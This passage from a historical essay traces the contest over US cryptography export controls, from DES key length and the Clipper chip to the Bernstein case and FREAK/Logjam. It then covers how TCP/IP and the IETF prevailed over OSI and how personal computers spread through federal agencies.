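The NSA also reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds basic research. One of these was for the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal's wording was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat". In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they ask it for support instead. The NSF funded both men anyway. Adleman's award required him to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. Rivest's university objected to those terms and negotiated different ones.

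The agency had more success with the Data Encryption Standard. It wanted IBM, which designed the cipher, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so removing eight cut the number by a factor of 256. Inman said publicly in 1979 that the claim of NSA tampering was "totally false", although declassified documents now show that the agency negotiated with IBM over the key length. According to the National Research Council, some of the agency's other changes strengthened the cipher against a method of attack that few outsiders knew about at the time.

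### The arguments for and against control

Security officials worried that foreign governments might use published research to adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn from it that their existing ones were weak. Publication also put American codes at risk, because encryption machines stay in service for a long time. In 1982 the United States still used some that dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. Wallerstein explains that a published discovery could make a machine unsafe decades before its replacement was due.

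By the 1990s, senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their access to foreign messages, but they told the National Research Council that export controls would delay this. The council found that the controls also served to give officials a chance to study and influence product designs, because every American company had to show its encryption product to the government before exporting it.

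Even weak encryption can hinder an intelligence agency. An interception system must record or discard each message within a fraction of a second. When few people use encryption, encrypted messages stand out and the system records them, but when many people do, those messages fill the agency's disks, even if analysts could eventually break any one of them. Diffie and Landau use this point to explain why limiting key length was an awkward compromise for both sides.

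Hellman accepted that secrecy had served the Allies well in the Second World War. But in his memo to Schwartz he argued that companies were now storing and sending valuable information by computer and needed protection the government was not going to provide. He therefore called poor commercial encryption "an internal national security threat". He had also asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they would not say. Government officials shared part of his concern, fearing that foreign agents might throw the economy into chaos by altering financial data. Wallerstein points out that too much secrecy about ciphers would make such attacks easier.

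Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption had spread more slowly than he expected and so had damaged intelligence less than he had feared. He added that today he would want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available. Hellman came to regret following his ego in the dispute instead of trying to work out who was right. The National Research Council thought that low demand and the controls themselves had probably both kept encryption rare, so its slow spread does not show that the controls were unnecessary.

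### Forty-bit keys

The State Department began loosening the licence rules in 1983, and in 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security agreed on a simpler export process for ordinary software. A product qualified if it used one of two approved ciphers with a key of at most 40 bits, and if any public-key method for exchanging those keys used numbers of at most 512 bits. The State Department sent the product's maker test data and a key. If the product encrypted the data correctly, it moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. Banks could export stronger products for financial transactions. The National Research Council looked for a technical reason for the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

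A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In the summer of 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez found the key to a test order sent to Netscape, the browser company, by trying keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same on one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, a rate that would cover every 40-bit key in 15 days. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would take 2¹⁶ times as long, or about 2,700 years.

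The limit also affected Americans, though no law required them to use weak encryption. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second, stronger version for customers at home would have cost more, would still have had to work with the export version, and would have made it clear to foreign buyers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Some organizations removed more than the rules required. Kerberos, a system that checks the identity of computer users, should have been largely exempt because its main purpose was not secrecy, but most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code to be safe. One company told the council that it had stripped every cryptographic feature from a product, including the exempt ones.

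Critics of the controls pointed to a survey that found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. Supporters replied that most of the world's traffic was still unencrypted. The council thought each side was partly right. Major foreign powers built their own strong ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. But American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in, so the controls did slow the everyday use of encryption.

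### The PGP investigation

Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies were soon circulating abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to that decision. MIT Press had published the program's entire source code on paper, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not try to stop it. Officials said they could control source code in electronic form but did not claim the same power over print. A reader abroad could therefore buy the book legally and scan it, while exporting the same text on a disk required an arms licence.

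Licensing worked for companies because they had products to sell and executives who could lose their right to export. But Zimmermann had given his program away, and prosecuting him would not have removed the copies other people already had.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with the Data Encryption Standard. The government worried that criminals would buy it to evade wiretaps, so it persuaded AT&T to use a new NSA chip, called Clipper, and promised to buy a large number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993.

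The scheme relied on key escrow, in which someone else holds a copy of a user's key. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how a wiretap would have worked.

1. The chips in the two telephones agree on a new 80-bit key for the call.
2. Each chip also sends a "law enforcement access field", which contains its serial number and an encrypted copy of that key.
3. The police record the call and the field, and use a key common to all the chips to read the serial number.
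4. Two government agencies, which each hold half of the key belonging to that chip, release their halves.
5. The police combine the halves, recover the key for the call and decrypt the recording.

Almost everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Labs, had obtained a related device from the NSA with permission to publish what he found. In a paper dated April 1994, he showed that users could keep the strong encryption while defeating the government's access. A chip would decrypt a call only after checking the field that gave the government access, but the check used only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. A user could find a false field by trial and error that the other chip would accept, and the police would recover nothing useful from it.

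On 2 June 1994, the government's standards agency, NIST, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop on users, which was true. It also quoted Blaze's estimate that the trick could take 28 minutes, too long for a telephone call, and said that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would find it simpler to buy a different device or encrypt the call twice. This was a reasonable defence of the chip, but it conceded a larger weakness in the policy. Because Clipper was voluntary, the criminals who most worried the police could avoid it.

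Blaze does not think the flaw killed Clipper. A central store of keys would have been a tempting target for spies, and the scheme required a special chip when software could encrypt a message for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it. Blaze also notes that in 2010 American investigators encountered encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never kept them from the evidence. Those figures cover court-ordered wiretaps, not foreign intelligence. They also predate the spread of messaging apps that encrypt everything automatically, so they are little help in judging how much difficulty the police have had since.

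### How the controls fell

Congress asked the National Research Council for advice during the debate over Clipper. Opponents of the controls expected a report that supported official policy, because thirteen of the sixteen committee members received security clearances and many had worked in government. In 1996 the council instead concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law restrict encryption within the United States and that the government gradually relax export controls but not abolish them. The committee members with clearances also judged that the public could debate the policy properly without classified material, which weakened a common official argument that critics would think differently if they knew the secrets.

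The administration retreated in stages. In late 1996 it moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. For the next two years it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover keys. It largely gave up that condition in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys. Later that year the administration persuaded 32 other countries to keep controls on mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. A 1999 report for the European Parliament described a large American and British interception network, and European governments became more interested in protecting their communications than in limiting encryption.

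The mathematician Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish a cipher he had designed as a student at Berkeley. The department told him that he needed an arms licence for the academic paper, the program and even the instructions in English. Bernstein sued in February 1995 to challenge the licensing rules. On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

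Government lawyers argued that source code differs from ordinary speech because it can control a machine. The majority replied that programmers also write it for other people to read, and that cryptographers express ideas in it much as mathematicians do in equations. The licence system was therefore a restraint on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They were supposed to decide within 90 days, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could not appeal to a court.

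This victory did not set a lasting precedent. The court withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the regulations before the rehearing took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but a judge dismissed that claim in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the rules harmed him personally (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). By then a government lawyer had told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). The case put pressure on the government, but the Supreme Court never decided whether publishing encryption code is protected speech.

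Congress added to the pressure in 1999, when a bill to free encryption exports passed all five House committees that had to consider it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself, which let it keep control of the details. The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. It let companies sell products with keys of any length to private customers in nearly every country after a single technical review. If they heard nothing within 30 days, they could start shipping. Programmers who gave away source code only had to email the bureau a copy or a web address.

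Diffie and Landau call this "virtually complete capitulation", but they note that companies still needed a licence to sell many products to foreign governments. Equipment for protecting a country's main communications networks, the chief target of American signals intelligence, also did not qualify for the most lenient rules. Although the administration gave up control of what individuals and businesses used, it therefore kept some control where it mattered most to the NSA.

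They attribute the government's retreat to several causes. The internet created demand for encryption and made software hard to stop at a border. Volunteer programmers around the world could add strong ciphers to open-source software, so the government had no single manufacturer to license. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build strong encryption into their products until they could export them.

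How long the controls lasted depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Year | Years until the rule of January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Act, an early basis for the controls | 1949 | 51 |
| Diffie and Hellman publish *New Directions in Cryptography* | 1976 | 24 |
| First civilian use of public-key cryptography | about 1980 | about 20 |
| Agreement on 40-bit exports | 1992 | 8 |

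The figure to compare with the other technologies is about 20 years, counted from first civilian use. If only rules on domestic use counted, civilians would still have been ahead in 2000, with a rule lead of at least 20 years. The export figure of zero is the better single figure because export rules in practice determined what many Americans could buy.

### What export-grade ciphers left behind

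In the 1990s, a web browser with strong encryption often had to connect to a server that had only the weaker, exportable kind, or the reverse. Engineers therefore built both strengths into the software and had the browser and server agree on one at the start of each connection. After 2000, almost nobody needed the weak option, but many servers still offered it.

In March 2015 researchers published FREAK, an attack that exploited servers' continued support for 512-bit RSA keys, the old export limit. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter their opening messages so that the server supplied a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug. By then anyone could factor a key of that size in several hours with about $100 of rented computing, and a server often used the same key for a long time. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted could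 still be made to supply such a key.

A second attack, Logjam, followed in May and did the same to Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Most servers with the weak option used one of a few well-known 512-bit primes, and most of the computation needed to solve the discrete logarithm problem depends only on the prime. After about a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers could break a connection that used it in a minute or two. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

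Engineers had added the old ciphers only because of the export rules, but they lasted fifteen years after that policy ended, an example of lock-in. Careless maintenance was partly to blame, since site owners could have switched the ciphers off at any time. Blaze identifies another harm that is harder to measure. Cryptographers spent the mid-1990s fighting over Clipper while other engineers were laying the foundations of the web, and he thinks the web's security suffered because they were absent.

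### Whether the cryptographers' norms survived

The outsiders of the 1970s followed two norms. They published their ciphers so that anyone could look for weaknesses, and they wanted only the people in a conversation to hold the keys, which is why Diffie objected to key distribution centres.

The norm of open publication in cryptography has survived, and the government has adopted it. The cipher in the government's Clipper chip was secret, but the US standard that replaced the Data Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, was chosen through an open international competition. Cryptographers never had a period free of regulation in which to establish the norm, so a norm can last without a long head start on regulation.

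Users still control their keys, but that control is less secure. The United States stopped promoting key escrow, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later removed a related export exemption, calling it obsolete. American officials have since had their own reason to support the cryptographers' view. Since 1994, federal law has let the government require telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. In late 2024, officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several of those companies and copied some of the information the companies held for police under court orders. That December, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. It updated this guidance in November 2025.

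In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that customers stored in its cloud service. Apple did not announce any such access, but in February it stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order that covered only British users.

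In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse. For an encrypted service, this would mean checking messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. Supporters argue that abusers otherwise share such images with little risk of discovery. Many cryptographers reply that a scanner on every phone defeats the purpose of encryption, because whoever controls the list of forbidden images could add other material to it. In November 2025 the EU member governments agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning but let companies continue to scan voluntarily.

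## Packet networks: state funding and self-governing engineers

While the NSA was trying to slow the spread of civilian cryptography, another part of the US Defense Department was paying civilian engineers to build computer networks and giving them unusual freedom to write the technical rules. These engineers were never far ahead of the government in inventing or using packet networks, but the internet still runs on protocols (shared rules for exchanging data) that they designed in the 1970s. Governments in Europe, North America and Asia backed an official alternative in the 1980s, but it failed.

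### How packets cross a network

A telephone exchange of the 1960s reserved a line for each call, even during silences. This suits computers badly because they send data in short bursts, as ibiblio's *Internet Pioneers* explains. Twenty terminals that each send data 5 per cent of the time would need twenty reserved lines, each idle 95 per cent of the time. If they instead shared a link with the capacity of three lines and sent at random moments, more than three would be active at once only about 1.6 per cent of the time, and the extra data could wait.

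Packet switching allows this kind of sharing. On the internet it works as follows.

1. The sending computer cuts a message into packets. It labels each with the destination's address, its own address and a number showing where the packet belongs in the message.
2. It sends each packet to the nearest router, a machine that connects several lines.
3. The router stores the packet briefly, reads the address, looks up the best next router in a table and forwards the packet. If the line is busy the packet waits, and if the queue is full the router discards it.
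4. Later routers do the same. Packets from one message may take different routes and arrive out of order.
5. The receiving computer sorts the packets and acknowledges those that arrived. The sender sends the missing ones again.

Engineers call these independent packets datagrams. The main alternative is a virtual circuit, which imitates a telephone call. Before any data moves, a request travels to the destination, and every switch on the way records an entry for the connection. All later packets follow that path and arrive in order, and the switches correct most errors themselves. If a switch on the path fails, the connection breaks and the computers have to set up another.

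Virtual circuits worked with simple terminals and let an operator plan capacity and bill much as it did for telephone calls, but they also left the operator in charge of each connection. In a datagram network the operator only moves packets, and the computers at the ends do the rest, so anyone who writes software for two of those computers can start a new service without asking the operator. Even the early ARPANET, which did more of the work inside the network than the internet does, left services to its users. According to *Data Communications Strategy*, a guide for federal agencies (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996), the ARPANET plan did not include mail, mailing lists or news, and the people who wanted them built them.

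*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts that IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, partly to protect revenue from their existing businesses. In 1975 an international group of researchers proposed a datagram standard to the committee that set telephone standards. Telephone engineers dominated the committee and rejected it as risky and untested. Louis Pouzin, the French engineer who had designed the datagram method, complained that they would accept packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". In 1976 the committee published its own virtual-circuit standard, X.25, which later carried France's national information service, Minitel. Pouzin's criticism annoyed French officials, and between 1975 and 1978 his network, Cyclades, lost its government funding.

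### Who paid for the early networks

Paul Baran worked at the RAND Corporation, a private research institute whose main client was the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted communications that would still work after a nuclear attack. Early on, Baran proposed relaying short messages between ordinary radio stations. According to the History of Computer Communications, the Air Force told him this might do for the president, but the armed forces needed far more capacity. He then designed a network that would cut all traffic into standard "message blocks". Each station would pass a block on as fast as it could, like a hot potato.

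Paul Baran first briefed the Air Force in the summer of 1961, according to Living Internet's *Paul Baran Invents Packet Switching*. RAND published his full design as *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), with a note that the Air Force had sponsored the research. In *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (August 1965), RAND urged the Air Force to develop the network, but the Air Force never built it.

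Donald Davies, who worked at the British government's National Physical Laboratory, had the same idea independently in 1965 and gave packets their name. The first packet network to connect distant sites was ARPANET, which began in 1969 with four research centres in California and Utah. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for it, mainly so that its researchers could share expensive computers. Mulvenna and Boland describe its purpose as preserving information during a foreign attack, a common confusion with Baran's project.

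ARPA wanted to connect ARPANET to its radio and satellite networks. In 1974 Vint Cerf, then at Stanford, and Bob Kahn of ARPA published a method for doing this that drew on Pouzin's datagrams. It became two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets from network to network, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts them in order and replaces lost ones. The protocols went through several major revisions before the Defense Department adopted them as standards in 1978. The National Academies attribute these revisions largely to what researchers learned by running the protocols.

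On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting ARPANET's old protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. By then the agency had paid for a version of TCP/IP in Berkeley's edition of Unix, an operating system many universities used. That funding probably did as much to spread the protocols as the order to switch, because it put working software on thousands of researchers' machines.

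### Requests for Comments and rough consensus

A graduate student in Los Angeles wrote the first Request for Comments (RFC) in April 1969. He and his colleagues had no clear authority to design anything, so they circulated their notes as suggestions and invited replies. The series grew into the internet's main technical record. It contains standards, experiments, opinions and some jokes, and anyone can read it for free.

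Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has done most of the work on standards. A new one normally goes through these steps.

1. Engineers form a working group on a narrow problem.
2. Someone posts a draft online. Anyone may criticise it on the group's mailing list or at a meeting, and people take part as individuals, not as delegates of a company or country.
3. Programmers write software from the draft and check whether their versions work together.
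4. The group's chair decides whether there is rough consensus, meaning that most participants agree and the group has dealt with the serious objections. Nobody counts votes.
5. A steering group reviews the draft and decides whether it may become a standard. The IETF can't compel anyone to use the result.

David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summed up the approach in 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Russell (2014) opens a chapter with these lines but titles it *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*. According to Andrew Sullivan, in an exchange quoted by Crocker (2026) in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Russell argues that the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department, while the official standards committees were in some ways more open.

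Russell's criticism is fair for the years before 1986. Cerf and Kahn worked with a small community of ARPA contractors, and in 1983 ARPA forced the rest of its network to adopt their protocols. The engineers were outsiders to IBM and the telephone monopolies, but less clearly outsiders to the government. The process later opened up, and attendance at IETF meetings rose from a few people to more than 700 by 1996. Most participants were still American, however, and people with commercial interests had come to outnumber academics.

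Testing drafts in use also assumes that mistakes are easy to find and correct. This may be why Vermeer suggests the internet's governance model for AI that poses minimal risks, but not for AI that could cause broad harm.

### The official alternative

In 1977 British computer companies proposed a complete set of open network standards through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They wanted computers of any make to be able to communicate with each other, which would weaken the hold of IBM and the telephone monopolies. The project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), divided networking into seven layers, from the cable at the bottom to email at the top, so that separate committees could work on each.

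Any interested party could join the standards committees, including companies with reasons to delay. The American delegate John Day recalled that IBM's representatives played the other delegates "like a violin". Computer engineers wanted datagrams, while telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits. The committees could not settle the argument, so they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complicated.

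Even so, OSI looked like the safer choice for much of the 1980s. Major computer companies had invested heavily in it. The internet was still a research network that barred commercial traffic from its main lines, so a business that wanted to connect different makes of computer had few other options. The US standards bureau, now NIST, promoted OSI while the Defense Department used TCP/IP. According to the engineering history site ETHW, they asked the National Research Council in May 1983 to compare the two, and in February 1985 the council recommended moving to OSI.

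The Pentagon accepted the advice. *A DoD Statement on Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (Latham, 1988) reproduces a July 1987 memo from Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense. He planned to make OSI the department's "sole mandatory interoperable protocol suite" two years after the government approved a standard for buying it. That approval came in February 1989, so on his schedule TCP/IP would have lost its official status in early 1991.

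The purchasing standard was the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), which specified the OSI options for federal buyers to order. It became mandatory in contracts for network products and services on 15 August 1990, according to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991). The internet's leaders promised to cooperate. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) gave the official view of the board that oversaw internet standards, which expected OSI to join TCP/IP on the network and GOSIP to grow in importance.

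### Why agencies kept using TCP/IP

GOSIP applied only to purchases. As Cerf and Mills explained, an agency did not have to replace a working network, or even use OSI when adding a few machines to it. It could buy other protocols alongside OSI, and its head could waive the requirement if OSI would cost too much or interfere with the agency's mission. NIST had no power to enforce the policy.

Agencies could therefore comply without changing what they used. In *OSI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Carpenter (2013) recalled hearing that staff at one laboratory network had to buy software that met the standard but "didn't have to open the box". Andrew Malis, a network engineer, remembered writing a plan to move a military network to OSI and was sure it went straight onto a shelf. In the same discussion, *GOSIP & compliance*, Lynch (2022) recalled that the training company Interop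 dropped its OSI courses by about 1991 after attracting only a few students. Crocker (2022), also in *GOSIP & compliance*, added that his firm had sold TCP/IP software to ISO's own computing department.

These people had worked on TCP/IP and were looking back after twenty or thirty years, and Carpenter was repeating someone else's story. But official documents from the time describe the same obstacles. Cerf and Mills listed unfinished OSI standards for routing, network management and directories, a shortage of products, and the large number of people already using TCP/IP. FOPG (1990), the federal group planning the change, noted that network managers usually cared more about keeping existing services running than about adding OSI. NIST acknowledged when it set up a review of the policy that OSI had fewer products available than the internet protocols.

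TCP/IP was also cheaper. Programmers could download its specifications and often the software, while companies had to buy OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Every new TCP/IP network gave other organisations another reason to join. Mulvenna and Boland put the internet at about 40,000 networks and 20 million users by January 1996.

Much of this advantage came from public money. While the Commerce Department was telling agencies to buy OSI as a replacement for TCP/IP, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) were paying for the TCP/IP networks that the agencies and universities used. Both kept up their support throughout the 1980s (Internet Hall of Fame, 2015), and the American engineers succeeded partly because of it. Cyclades, which used much the same design, closed after the French government withdrew its funding.

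ARPA's 1983 order shows that a mandate could work, but it had advantages that GOSIP lacked. The agency owned the network, the software was ready, and anyone who ignored the order lost their connection.

In September 1993 NIST set up a panel of nine federal officials to review the policy. Scott Bradner, a member of the IETF's steering group, wrote in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that the reason was the continued growth in the use of TCP/IP five years after the government had chosen OSI. The panel proposed treating IETF standards as equal to those of official bodies. It received 81 comments, which Milo Medin, a panel member from NASA, summarised in NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*. American organisations favoured the proposal by two to one, those abroad opposed it by three to one, and most standards organisations objected strongly. Only a few federal agencies replied.

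Medin told the IETF that networks would converge through "market forces, not Government fiat". This left out the role of public funding, including its support for the science network that Medin helped to run for NASA. Another panel member, Stephen Wolff, came from the NSF, so the panel was hardly neutral. But its conclusion was modest. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), the panel concluded that no single set of protocols could meet every government need and that agencies should choose for themselves. On 15 May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify OSI after four years and nine months, and named the IETF among the bodies whose standards agencies could use.

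The engineers' victory also locked in some of their own mistakes. IP addresses were 32 bits long, which allowed about 4.3 billion of them, too few for a worldwide network. In July 1992 the internet's leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol with longer addresses. Hundreds of engineers protested and removed those leaders from their positions. The IETF designed a replacement, IPv6, but Russell found that it still carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic in 2013, seventeen years after it was defined. This was ordinary lock-in, since anyone who switched early still had to support the old addresses to reach everybody else.

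### The government gives up the backbone

The NSF paid for regional university networks from 1985 and for a national backbone, NSFNET, to connect them from 1987. It restricted the backbone to research and education until 1992, when it changed its policy to allow commercial traffic. By then private companies were building their own backbones. On 30 April 1995, two weeks before the end of the GOSIP mandate, the NSF shut NSFNET down. The regional networks bought their long-distance connections from commercial carriers, which exchanged traffic at a few shared points the NSF had helped set up.

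The government kept no lasting control over how those carriers dealt with one another. The carriers agreed in private contracts which networks to connect to and at what price. The engineers' standards covered the format of a packet but not the terms on which companies should carry it, so privatisation left the protocols unchanged and let the owners of the lines settle the commercial terms.

### The refusal to standardise wiretapping

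In 1999 an IETF group working on internet telephony asked whether its standard should include features to help police wiretap calls. Telephone companies had long built such features into their equipment, often because the law required it. The IETF had never done so, and its leaders opened the question to everyone. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss it, and about a tenth of them posted. At a meeting in Washington, 29 people spoke. Their views ranged from "governments have no right to wiretap" to the argument that someone would build the feature anyway, so the IETF might as well do it properly. In a show of hands, many people opposed wiretapping features and very few supported them, but a sizeable share abstained.

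The IETF formally declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards (IETF 2000). It took no moral position, because its members did not agree on one, and gave practical reasons instead. Laws on wiretapping differ between countries, and an IETF standard has to work in all of them. A wiretap also requires a way to copy a conversation without the speakers' knowledge, so a system that includes one can't guarantee privacy even when nobody is using the wiretap. The extra complexity also creates openings for intruders. The IETF added that existing diagnostic tools let an operator copy unencrypted traffic, and that it knew of no engineering method for wiretapping traffic that users had encrypted properly.

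This refusal hindered governments less than it might seem, because the engineers could keep wiretapping out of the shared standard but had no power to keep it out of the equipment. The IETF had also said that companies that designed wiretapping features should publish them so that others could look for flaws. Cisco, a leading maker of routers, later published its design in an RFC, and the IETF's steering group attached a note explaining why it left such designs to individual companies. In 2005 American regulators extended the wiretapping law for telephone companies to broadband providers.

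### The four leads for packet networks

Counting from ARPANET's start in 1969 gives the following results.

| Measure | Civilian date | State date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Baran, 1961 | Davies, 1965 | +4 years at most |
| Use | ARPANET's universities, 1969 | Davies's laboratory, about 1970 | about zero |
| Scale | ARPANET's universities, 1969 | most US agencies, about 1996 | about +27 years |
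| Rule | ARPANET's universities, 1969 | first US licences for packet carriers, about 1974 | about +5 years |

The invention lead depends on how we classify Baran. He chose the design and RAND published it, so he counts as a civilian if the test is who decides what to build. But he was working on an Air Force problem with Air Force money, and the Air Force heard about the idea as soon as he worked it out. If he counts as part of the state, no civilian made the invention independently and the lead is undefined. Either way, the government was not behind in practice.

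A one-year gap in use is too small to mean much. ARPA owned the network the universities were using, and a British government laboratory was running its own packet network at about the same time.

The end date for scale comes from Mulvenna and Boland, who wrote in January 1996 that government agencies relied on the internet to log in to distant computers. Remote login is only one task, so routine use may have come a few years later. Counting from 1983, when ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, would shorten the scale lead to about 13 years. The Defense Department was well ahead of the rest of the government.

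The five-year rule lead applies to companies that sold packet services. The Federal Communications Commission licensed one of the first, Telenet, as a carrier in 1974, though in 1980 it decided to leave most computer services on telephone lines unregulated. The research internet went longer without outside rules. ARPA set conditions for using its own network, but the first important court decision came in 1990, when a jury convicted Robert Morris over his self-copying program. That year, federal agencies also had to start ordering OSI products. For the engineers who designed the internet, the more useful figure is therefore 21 years.

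### Whether the engineers' norms survived

The engineers followed two norms well before governments and large companies took up the internet. They published standards that anyone could read, criticise and use for free, and they built a network that carried packets without regard to their content, so that people at its edges could invent new services. They refused to standardise wiretapping in 2000, after governments and large companies had taken up the internet, so that refusal can't show what an early lead achieves.

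Open standards have survived, although large companies now have more influence over them. Google developed QUIC, a faster alternative to TCP, and ran it between its own browser and servers for years before the IETF finished a standard version in 2021. Few outsiders could have tested a protocol on that scale. But the IETF's engineers changed the design substantially, and anyone may now use the result.

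The norm of carrying packets regardless of content has fared worse, though the protocols have hardly changed. The early engineers designed for the failure of lines and routers and left the ownership of services to others. TCP/IP does not limit how much of the world's traffic can depend on one company. In October 2025 a fault in one group of Amazon data centres disrupted banks, games and messaging services in many countries, and in November a failure at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, made many popular sites unreachable.

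Governments also found that they could control a datagram network, without changing its protocols, by controlling the places where it crossed a border. China opened its first full internet connection in 1994, and by 1996 it required all international traffic to pass through official gateways. Filters there discard packets bound for forbidden sites, or send forged replies that make the two computers close the connection. A 2019 Russian law requires network operators to install equipment for inspecting and blocking traffic.

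In 2019 Huawei and several other Chinese organisations also proposed replacing the protocols. They took their design, called New IP, to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency where governments vote rather than individual engineers. Critics, including European governments and the IETF, argued that New IP would duplicate existing work and could give operators more control over users. The union did not adopt it.

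## Personal computers: from hobby clubs to government offices

The US government paid for the early internet, but it bought its first personal computers much as any other customer did. Hobbyists had been building and using small computers for years before federal offices owned many. Once officials saw what the machines could do, they bought them so quickly that some agencies no longer knew how many they had.

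### The hobbyists' machines

In January 1975 the magazine *Popular Electronics* put a kit computer, the Altair 8800, on its cover. MITS, a small company in New Mexico, sold it for about $400. The basic kit had 256 bytes of memory, enough for three or four lines of text. It had no keyboard or screen, so its owner entered a program by flipping switches and read the result from a row of lights. MITS still received thousands of orders within months.

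That March, about thirty enthusiasts met in a garage in Menlo Park, California, and founded the Homebrew Computer Club, where members swapped parts, circuit diagrams and programs. One member, Steve Dompier, used his Altair to play a Beatles song through a radio placed next to it. *Waves Of Interference* (Smith, 2025) explains that this worked because the Altair had no metal shielding, so its circuits acted as a radio transmitter. The same fault in later machines led to the first federal limits written for computers.

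Steve Wozniak, another member, showed the club his design for the first Apple computer and handed out copies of the circuit diagram. The Apple II followed in 1977, already assembled and with a keyboard. In 1979 VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, gave office workers a reason to want one. It linked a grid of figures with formulas, so if an official changed one figure, such as a salary, the program recalculated every total that depended on it. IBM, the dominant computer company, launched its own personal computer in August 1981, so a large civilian company had adopted the technology before most of the government did.

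### Counting the government's computers

The best early figures on personal computers in the federal government come from *Federal Government Information Technology* (1986), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. The office surveyed the 13 cabinet departments and 20 independent agencies, and 142 of their component units replied. They reported 2,307 personal computers, then usually called microcomputers, in 1980 and about 100,000 in 1985. That is a 43-fold rise in five years, with the number doubling about every 11 months on average.

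The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, counted 469,582 personal computers in government at the end of 1987, nearly double the number a year earlier, according to the trade newspaper GCN. The Army and the Air Force each had more than 100,000. The government then had a little over two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service and about two million people in uniform, so it had roughly one computer for every nine people. In 1985 it had one for about every forty.

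| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2,307 | machines owned, as agencies reported in a later survey |
| 1983 | 210,000 | an estimate from a national total |
| Fiscal year 1984 | 37,277 | one year's purchases |
| 1985 | about 100,000 | machines owned, from the same survey as the 1980 figure |
| End of 1987 | 469,582 | machines owned, as counted by GSA |

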